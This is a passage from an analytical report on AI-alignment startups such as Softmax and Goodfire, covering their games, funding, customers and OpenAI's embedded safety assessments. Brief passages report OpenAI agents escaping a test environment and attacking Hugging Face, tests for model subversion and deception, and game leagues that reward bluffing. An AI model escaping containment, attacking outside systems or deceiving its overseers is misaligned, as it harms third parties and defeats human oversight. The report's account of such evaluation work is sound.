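The first game was Cogs vs Clips. In the original version, agents called Cogs try to survive on an asteroid while producing and protecting objects called HEARTs and fending off a hostile swarm called the Clips. The Cogs can communicate only by moving and showing small symbols, such as a heart, so they have to guess their teammates' intentions from limited signals and make their own easy to read. Shear had described this skill to Krier, and the game tests it in a simplified form that a program can score.

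In a later version, the teams compete with the Clips for territory. Each Cog sees only a small part of the map and can pick up equipment for one of four roles. Miners gather resources, Aligners capture neutral junctions, Scramblers disrupt enemy junctions, and Scouts explore. Capturing a junction uses up a heart and a unit of influence, and the team earns points at every step for the territory it holds. No role can succeed alone, since an Aligner runs out of supplies without Miners and can't take enemy junctions until a Scrambler has disrupted them.

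A policy may earn a high rating because it works well with unfamiliar teammates, or because it is so good at the game that any team improves when it joins. Softmax's software could help distinguish the two, because developers could also test a policy on a team made up only of its own copies. A policy that did very well with its copies but badly in mixed teams would be skilled at the game but a poor partner.

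A more basic limit is that teammates share a score, so an agent's own interest never conflicts with the group's. The benchmark can therefore measure whether an agent is able to align, but not whether it would choose to when betrayal benefited it more. Softmax acknowledged that its first games used fixed goals. It planned harder games in which agents would have to develop shared goals and eventually shared values, and it wanted to add human players. Results would begin to bear on the objection about people only after those changes, and the people would still be on the same team.

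No published result links a high league rating to better treatment of people or to good behaviour outside the game. In October 2026, Softmax's *Essays and research* page listed eight pieces, none with a title that mentioned an experiment. Softmax also gave a technical talk on how it evolves cooperation, but its *Media* page lists the date as 28 July 2025, before most of this work was public.

### The red button and the blue button

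The closest thing to a published finding concerns language models, which the first programme had left out. *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026) discusses a poll that spread on Twitter. In the poll's scenario, everyone in the world privately presses either a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everybody survives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red survive.

Pressing red looks rational because anyone who does so survives whatever others do, and if everyone reasons the same way, nobody dies. Yatharth Agarwal, who works at Softmax, accepts that this argument is valid (apart from the tiny chance of a tie) but thinks it leaves out the most important fact, how other people will actually choose. Among 1,000 people, 100 blue votes mean 100 deaths, 499 mean 499, and 501 mean none. The worst case is a population that is evenly split and cannot predict its own vote. Everyone survives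 only if all 1,000 press red or more than half press blue, and the second is easier when some people, such as small children, will press blue anyway.

Agarwal compared models from the same families at different levels of reasoning effort. Those that answered quickly often leaned towards blue, while those that reasoned more explicitly tended towards red, often arguing that red is always safe. Agarwal suggests that quick answers repeat a social habit learned from human text, whereas training on mathematics and code teaches models to ignore the social setting and work out the best move. Agarwal warns that the results are inconclusive, because models can play different characters and small changes in wording alter their answers.

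The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites a 2025 study by Li and Shirado with a similar result, in which models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas. But in the foundation's own experiments, recent models consistently chose the selfish action in one-off dilemmas, with reasoning switched on or off. This suggests that the quick, cooperative answer Agarwal describes may not be general. The button poll is also an odd test of cooperation because everyone survives if everyone presses red, whereas in a standard social dilemma everyone loses if everyone is selfish.

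The post mainly proposes a kind of training called "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution". Language models learned some programming from the code in their training data, and got much better once developers rewarded them for code that ran correctly. Agarwal expects the same of social reasoning. The training data also includes a great deal about cooperation, but to cooperate reliably, models may need rewards in settings where bargaining, reputation and repairing trust have real consequences.

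It is harder to decide what to reward in cooperation than in code, which either passes its tests or fails them. If agents are rewarded with points, they may learn to cooperate only when it earns them points. One early critic of Softmax thought the real question was whether its agents would adopt cooperative values deeply or only use them as a means to an end. Agarwal does not claim to have settled this, and concedes in the post that a world of many competing agents could make them better at hiding their motives, and that human cooperation has coexisted with slavery and factory farming.

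### From CoGames to Coworld

In the June 2025 interview, Shear reportedly said Softmax had no business model yet. He compared it to a drug company, which has to discover something before it can sell anything, and added that Softmax might sell the infrastructure it was building if that turned out to be valuable.

The comparison with drugs makes the plan look better than it is. A company that finds a useful molecule can patent it and charge for each dose, but a general principle of alignment would be hard to own, and Shear doesn't seem to want to own it. On the a16z podcast in November 2025, which The Cognitive Revolution later rebroadcast, he said of the problem that "if someone beats us, thank God." That attitude is admirable in a researcher but unusual in a chief executive with venture investors. Softmax was therefore more likely to sell its infrastructure.

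Softmax distributed Cogs vs Clips through CoGames, an open-source package that let anyone train agents and enter the league. The company retired the package in May 2026. Softmax's *cogames* (2026), the final release, signed on 30 May, contains no working software and directs users to a replacement, Coworld. Softmax repackaged the game for Coworld but did not transfer the command-line tools, because the infrastructure they needed no longer existed.

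A coworld is a multiplayer game that follows Softmax's technical rules, so that other people's agents can join it. The company hosts these games, which makes it less like a laboratory with one experiment and more like a games platform. A developer uses it in a few steps, which Softmax sets out in its guides:

1. Choose a game and read its rules.
2. Write a player program and package it so that Softmax's computers can run it.
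3. Upload it, which stores a version without entering it in any contest.
4. Ask for test matches against chosen opponents, then study the results, logs and replays. These can stay private.
5. Submit a version to a league, where it plays ranked matches against other people's programs.

By autumn 2026, Softmax was presenting its platform as a place where people and their coding agents compete together. A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs software, in this case the program that plays the game. Someone might ask Claude to build a player, watch it lose, and then have Claude read the replay and rewrite the player overnight. On its site, Softmax also suggests comparing Claude with OpenAI's Codex, or training a new model from scratch. Anyone can publish a new coworld on the company's servers for free.

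The range of games grew quickly. In August 2026, Softmax's *Observatory*, the part of its site for watching matches, listed 44 coworlds. Some are cooperative, such as a platform game in which players stand on one another to reach a flag. Others mix cooperation and competition. In one, three to six agents negotiate in public and private, but their promises are not binding. Many are contests, including a StarCraft free-for-all in which the last player standing wins. Liar's Dice and several werewolf games reward bluffing. In a battle royale called Zero Sum, the members of the last surviving team compete against each other in the finale.

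These games test something different from the original benchmark, where a policy could rise only by helping its team. An agent that climbs a werewolf league has learned to deceive other players or to catch them deceiving, and the ranking doesn't distinguish trustworthy players from convincing liars. Softmax could reasonably answer that real social life includes rivals and liars, and that an agent that has met only friendly teammates will be easy to exploit. Agarwal's list of skills to train also includes bargaining and forming coalitions, which need some conflict of interest. Still, for the leagues to serve organic alignment, someone would have to check what the winners learned and whether it carries over to other settings. Softmax records replays and match reports that could support such a study, but it has not published one.

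Encultured AI had planned a game in which AI systems would live among human players, and Softmax came closer to building one. However, Softmax's human users mostly coach from outside the game, so the people an AI might harm are not in it.

### Who might pay

The frontier labs are the most obvious customers. They train models with rewards and need environments that score behaviour automatically, and Softmax's site advertises "verified reward". They also expect their agents to meet other agents more often. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that interactions between agents could exceed those between people, though it notes a lot of uncertainty about what this will look like at scale. A lab that expects this might pay for private access to dozens of social games with a steady supply of unfamiliar opponents.

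Such a sale would fit Hobbhahn's warning about safety companies that drift into selling training environments. Softmax would be selling to developers that Shear thinks can't study alignment properly because they are under too much pressure to release products. Those developers could use the games to make agents better at negotiating without making the agents care about anyone.

Individual developers might also pay for extra test matches, faster computers or private results, much as they pay to host other software, but hobbyists may enjoy the leagues without ever paying. Softmax could also charge the studios or sponsors behind new games, though it currently hosts their games for free. Some of its coworlds are versions of games that other companies own, such as *World of Warcraft* and *Magic: The Gathering*, which could complicate selling access to those coworlds.

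No one is known to be paying for Softmax's platform. The company names no customers, and neither its site nor its developer guides give a price. Companies often offer free hosting to attract users before charging them, so the lack of a price in the platform's first months doesn't mean Softmax has given up on revenue. But it has not yet shown that anyone will pay for its games.

### Backers and present state

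Deep Tech Week's *Softmax*, an events organiser's profile from May 2026, lists Andreessen Horowitz, Lionheart Ventures and Plural as investors in 2025 and gives the amount as undisclosed. The evidence for the three investors varies. Plural's *Softmax* lists the company as an investment by the firm, which also backed Conjecture. Lionheart's founder, David Langer, sits on Softmax's board. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large venture firm, published an interview with Shear, *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares* (2025), but that page does not mention an investment, so the profile is the only evidence that the firm invested.

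Outsiders can't estimate the company's runway without knowing how much it has raised, but its costs have probably risen. By autumn 2026 its team page listed 23 people, including Shear and Bloomin, compared with about ten at the launch. If each person cost $200,000 a year, the team would cost $4.6 million a year before any spending on computers.

Goldstein is no longer among the working founders. The team page lists him as "Board Member and Founder Emeritus" and credits him with bringing the organic alignment thesis into the company's research. When and why he stepped back is unconfirmed. The thesis may still be influential, since he kept a board seat, but the remaining founders have backgrounds in consumer internet companies and infrastructure, which are better suited to building a hosted platform than to developing a theory of cells.

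Softmax now describes itself as an independent research lab supported by a small group of individuals and organisations that share its goal. A charity might describe its donors this way, but Softmax's backers Plural and Lionheart are venture firms, and "independent research lab" has no legal meaning. Softmax may use this description because its investors are patient, or simply because it has no sales to report.

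Softmax's stated purpose has changed very little. The company still defines organic alignment much as it did in 2025 and says that everything it does serves that mission. In October 2026, Bloomin and Shear published two essays on alignment, one about where trust in AI systems comes from and one surveying the field's main approaches and who funds them. The platform also grew out of the research, which required software for many agents learning at once. Softmax had to build that software for its simulations, and Shear had mentioned selling it a year before Coworld replaced CoGames. On this evidence, Softmax changed its product without abandoning its purpose, a smaller change than Encultured AI's move into healthcare.

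The company's measurements have changed more. The benchmark measured which agents make their teams better, a criterion that came directly from the theory. The leagues mostly measure which agents win, and Softmax invites users on its site to "level up" their coding agents. A user can do that without having heard of organic alignment, and Softmax could run the platform successfully even if the theory were false.

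## How the companies compare on money, buyers and survival

In this table, "by" marks the earliest year in which a company clearly existed, where its exact founding date is unconfirmed.

| Company | Founded | First agenda | Money raised and evidence for it | Intended buyer | Latest known product | Last dated activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 2021 | Extending human values to new situations | $730,000 from individuals; one press report | Businesses that build or run AI | Open-source prompt checker | November 2025 |
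| Conjecture | 2022 | Theory of language models; interpretability | $10 million to $25 million; unconfirmed | Businesses and software developers | Tactics, a tool for building automations | December 2024 |
| Encultured AI | 2021 or 2022 | A video game for testing AI systems | $4.1 million; one database, unconfirmed | Patients and clinicians | HealthcareAgents, a patient service | 2024 |
| Leap Labs | By 2023 | An interpretability engine for any model | $230,000 grant, confirmed by the donor; the rest unconfirmed | Crop and materials scientists | Discovery Engine | Unconfirmed |
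| Tilde | 2024 | Tools for reading and steering models | $8 million; outside accounts only, unconfirmed | Companies that train models | Aurora, a training method | May 2026 |
| Guide Labs | By 2024 | Inherently interpretable models | $9.3 million; company announcement | Lenders and others who must explain decisions | Clarity, a chat service | August 2026 |
| Softmax | By 2025 | Organic alignment | Undisclosed | Developers of AI agents | Coworld, a games platform | October 2026 |

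Guide Labs is the only one of the seven companies that announced its funding total itself. Another outside source, Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture firm, reports that Tilde raised $8 million from Khosla Ventures. The highest figures for all seven add up to about $47 million, counting nothing for Softmax. Goodfire, the larger interpretability company, raised more than that in a single round in April 2025.

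### Three kinds of change

Guide Labs still sells what it set out to build. The other six companies have changed course.

Aligned AI, Conjecture, Tilde and Softmax kept roughly the same aim but changed their products. Conjecture fits this least well, because it also narrowed its aim from alignment to control. Leap Labs kept its method and took it to a new industry. Encultured AI adopted a new aim, though Critch sees healthcare as another route to his original aim.

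A company may stop pursuing its original research even if its aim stays the same. A donor who wanted better interpretability methods may still get some from Leap Labs, although the company now serves other industries. An investor who backed Aligned AI's work on concept extrapolation owns part of a company that gives away a prompt checker built without that technique.

There is no sign that a paying customer caused any of these changes. Kat Woods worried that customers with short-term needs would divert safety companies from their goals, but this can only happen to companies that have customers. Hopes of future customers did influence Conjecture and Leap Labs, whereas Critch moved into healthcare because of his own theory.

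### Frontier labs and their own researchers

No frontier lab is on record as buying anything from the seven companies. The labs employ their own alignment and interpretability researchers, and Contrary Research counts such teams among the main risks to Goodfire. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said his company will invest significantly in reliably detecting problems in models by 2027. Groups such as EleutherAI give away interpretability tools. Large technology companies sometimes hire a startup's staff without buying the startup.

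But a lab's own researchers can't give it an outside opinion, however good they are. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, and the non-profits METR and Transluce, which both evaluate AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI will show them source code, training data and unfinished versions of its models where an assessment requires it. OpenAI also links the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

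Goodfire's researchers will monitor training runs and look for faults, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so their assignment is less like an audit. The blogger Zvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. If it is, a well-funded lab with its own researchers still sees a use for an outside interpretability company. It has not been confirmed whether OpenAI is paying Goodfire, or how much.

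The opening for suppliers is narrow, though. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. All four assignments also concern models OpenAI is training or using now, so a startup whose theory might help with some future system would have had little to offer.

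### Regulated businesses and the European delay

Conjecture's claim to have enterprise customers is the best evidence that a regulated business has paid any of the seven companies. Conjecture did not name those customers, and they may not have been regulated. Guide Labs hopes to sell to lenders but has not named any.

Law could create the demand these companies have struggled to find. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight, and make each system transparent enough for the business using it to interpret its output. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan.

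Many of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. High-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as hiring and lending, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

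The postponement for hiring and lending tools is sixteen months, which is a long time for a startup. Suppose a company raised $5 million in February 2025 to help lenders explain their decisions, and spends $2.5 million a year, so its money lasts until February 2027. Under the old timetable, it would have had six months to sell to lenders already under a legal duty. Under the new one, it runs out of money ten months before the duty begins, and needs about $2.1 million more to last until then. Some lenders will buy early because they need time to install and test a system, but the delay lets them start later too. On a rough estimate of its costs, Guide Labs has money until early 2028, only a few months after the duty begins for lenders.

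The Act may also create less demand for alignment research than founders hope. A lender can keep records and appoint a human reviewer without anyone looking inside its model. Contrary Research puts the market for explainable AI at about $10 billion in 2025 and about $25 billion by 2030, but those figures cover the whole category and don't show how much would go to companies that study a model's internal activity.

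### Developers and scientists

Software developers have mostly received these companies' work for free. Aligned AI released its prompt checker as open source, Tilde did the same with its software for mixture-of-experts models, and Softmax hosts other people's games without charge. Benchify, the one business known to have tried Tilde's steering, never put it into production. The only known price connected with any of the seven companies is $5 a month for Critch's chat service.

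Leap Labs has no confirmed customer among scientists either, and Encultured AI's patients fall outside all four groups of buyers.

After more than four years, no named customer is known to have paid any of the seven companies. Perhaps nobody wants to buy such work, or perhaps small private companies don't disclose their sales. Goodfire is a useful comparison because it has named partners and some of its prices are public.

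### What Goodfire sold

Eric Ho published a list of business ideas for alignment in December 2023. Six months later he founded Goodfire with Dan Balsam, a colleague from RippleMatch, and Tom McGrath, who had helped start DeepMind's interpretability team. They registered it as a public benefit corporation. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) described the company's first product as tools that would let developers find faults in a model and edit its behaviour.

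Goodfire's main product, Ember, came out in December 2024 and let developers steer open models with sparse autoencoders, much as Tilde had done for Benchify. SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025) gives the example of an engineer who asks for puns in every reply. Ember automatically finds and adjusts the relevant parts of the model.

According to Contrary Research, Goodfire charged $0.35 to $1.90 per million tokens, depending on model size, and limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer that used the larger model at this limit continuously for a year would process about 26 billion tokens and pay about $50,000. Goodfire would have needed eighty such customers just to pay twenty employees $200,000 each, and few customers would use the service that heavily. It may have agreed higher limits with some of them, but at these prices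 developer tools could hardly support a research lab.

Contrary Research names three early users of Ember: the Japanese internet company Rakuten, Apollo Research, and Haize Labs, which tests AI models by attacking them. It reported that by August 2025 the number of tokens Ember processed was nearly tripling every month. Hundreds of researchers were using it, though researchers usually have little to spend.

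Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors in the April 2025 round, which Menlo Ventures led. Anthropic put in only $1 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. That was 2% of the round and, at the $200 million valuation Contrary Research gives, bought about half a percent of the company. Public praise from Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, probably helped Goodfire more than the money.

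Goodfire was already working with scientists by then. It had searched Evo 2, a DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute, for features that matched known parts of a genome. Its blog also lists partnerships in materials science in July 2025 and in genomic medicine, with the Mayo Clinic, that September. An interpretability company has a stronger case for its work with scientific models than with chatbots. Anyone can read a chatbot's answer, but a genomics model's output is hard for people to read because, as Goodfire points out, both its input and its output are in the "language" of DNA.

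In February 2026, Goodfire raised another $150 million and said its platform had two main uses, designing models and making scientific discoveries. As evidence, it claimed to have halved one language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) by using interpretability during training. It also claimed to have identified a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease) for detecting Alzheimer's by studying a model built by the company Prima Mente.

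Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* explains that the company's current product, Silico, includes an agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. Silico costs business customers $1,000 a month per user, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, while projects that Goodfire staffs with its own engineers can easily cost $1 million or more. A single $2 million project would bring in as much revenue as forty customers using Ember at its limit for a year. That difference may explain much of the move away from cheap developer tools.

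Leap Labs had also moved into science, and Tilde into improving how people train models. Goodfire did both with far more money than either, so a lack of money can't be the only reason interpretability companies leave their first market.

### Customers or investors

Goodfire's revenue is unconfirmed. The company calls Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft partners, which could mean a paid contract, a free trial or joint research. Its seven-figure projects are better evidence of paying customers, but the number sold is also unconfirmed. If investors valued Goodfire at twenty times its annual revenue, a generous multiple, its $1.25 billion valuation in February 2026 would imply sales of $62.5 million a year. Reaching that would take about 31 projects at $2 million each, or about 5,200 users of Silico.

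Investors' enthusiasm is much better documented. Goodfire's valuation rose more than sixfold in under ten months, but this is weak evidence of demand from customers because investors were funding AI of every kind at the time. AI companies received $355.9 billion of the $412.7 billion invested in American startups in the first half of 2026, according to SimpleClosure's *The H1 2026 Shutdown Report* (2026).

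Investors might also have profited without any customers. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. At $5 billion, the investors of April 2025 would have made about 22 times their money, allowing for dilution in the February round but not for any other new shares. The Information also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested during the talks in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had once worked at OpenAI. A lab's interest in buying a company for its people doesn't show that anyone wants the product.

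Goodfire stayed independent because its managers thought that selling to several AI developers could be worth more in the long run, according to IT之家. They evidently expect strong demand from labs, but that doesn't show that labs are buying. Goodfire is also an awkward choice as an independent assessor of OpenAI, because OpenAI recently tried to buy it and OpenAI's rival Anthropic owns a small part of it.

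Goodfire's success is good evidence that investors and at least one lab want to own an interpretability company, but weaker evidence that customers will pay enough to support one.

### Why a test report is easier to sell

Gray Swan, Haize Labs and Irregular sell safety testing and security work. They ought to be easier to finance than a company with a theory of alignment, because their work is closer to the labs' everyday problems. However, the value of their contracts is unconfirmed, and OpenAI's November 2026 agreements are a better guide to what a lab will commission.

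Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine four claims, which Zvi quotes. One is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo will then publish two reports. At $200,000 a year each, six people for four months would cost about $400,000 in salaries, so both sides could work out a price before starting. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller job, in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception and similar behaviour.

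A manager can approve a testing job because it has a fixed scope and an end date. If the testers find a fault, the lab can try to fix it before release, and if they find none, it can show the report to regulators and customers. The lab doesn't have to rebuild its model to use the report. It will need a new report when the model changes, so a testing company can sell to the same customer repeatedly.

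In 2022, by contrast, Aligned AI could have offered a lab only research. Its founders were looking for principles that would let an AI extend human values correctly, with no delivery date and a real chance of finding nothing. If they had succeeded and published the principles, the lab's competitors could have used them for free, so the lab would have paid for all of the research and received only part of the benefit.

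A lab also has some control over what testers can report. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argued that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. A testing company that depends on a few labs for its income has a reason to soften its complaints.

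A test does not guarantee safety. OpenAI was in talks to buy Trail of Bits, a firm that audits software security, according to Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal*. Two cryptocurrency services that Trail of Bits had audited, Balancer and Bunni Finance, lost $129 million and $8 million to attackers in 2025. Customers still buy audits because they catch some faults and show that the company took care. But when a test finds that an AI model tends to deceive, knowing how to remove that tendency requires the kind of research that is hard to sell.

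### How long companies last after raising money

SimpleClosure, which helps founders shut their companies down, found a median of 2.28 years between a company's last fundraising and its closure in the first half of 2026. The figure covers only its own clients, all of which closed, so it can't be used to predict whether a particular company will fail. For example, if 100 startups raised money in the same month and 40 eventually closed, half of them within 2.28 years, only 20 of the original 100 would have closed by then.

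Guide Labs most likely closed its seed round in November 2024, and 2.28 years from then is early 2027, about nine months before the European duties on lending begin. If it raised the money in December 2025 instead, the same interval ends in spring 2028.

The interval has passed for the companies with the oldest known rounds. It ended between spring 2024 and spring 2025 for Conjecture, depending on when in 2022 it raised its money, and around the end of 2025 for Aligned AI. Both companies went quiet at about the time when a failing startup typically closes. Their silence is consistent with closure, but they may only have stopped posting. For Encultured AI, the interval ended in mid-2025, if the database's date for its round is correct.

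SimpleClosure also reports that only 24% of companies that raised a seed round of at least $1 million in 2023 got past that stage, down from 55% or higher through 2020. None of the seven companies has a confirmed later round, although Encultured AI's last one is listed in the database as a Series A. If each had a 24% chance of raising a later round, the chance that none did would be about 15%. That is low but not remarkable, especially since Tilde, Guide Labs and Softmax have had less time to try. The seven companies' record so far doesn't show that alignment companies do worse than other startups.

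Founders often stop before the money runs out. Among SimpleClosure's clients that gave a reason for closing, 28.1% had run short of money, while 27.6% cited a change of priorities, burnout or conflict between founders. SimpleClosure sells orderly closures, so it has an interest in making an early exit look sensible. AI founders may also be able to sell to a buyer that mainly wants their staff. Such purchases rose from 181 in 2024 to 322 in 2025, according to figures SimpleClosure takes from the data company PitchBook. AI labs are also among the most active buyers of the code, data and equipment that closed startups leave behind, so a lab that never bought an alignment company's product may still acquire its researchers or code.
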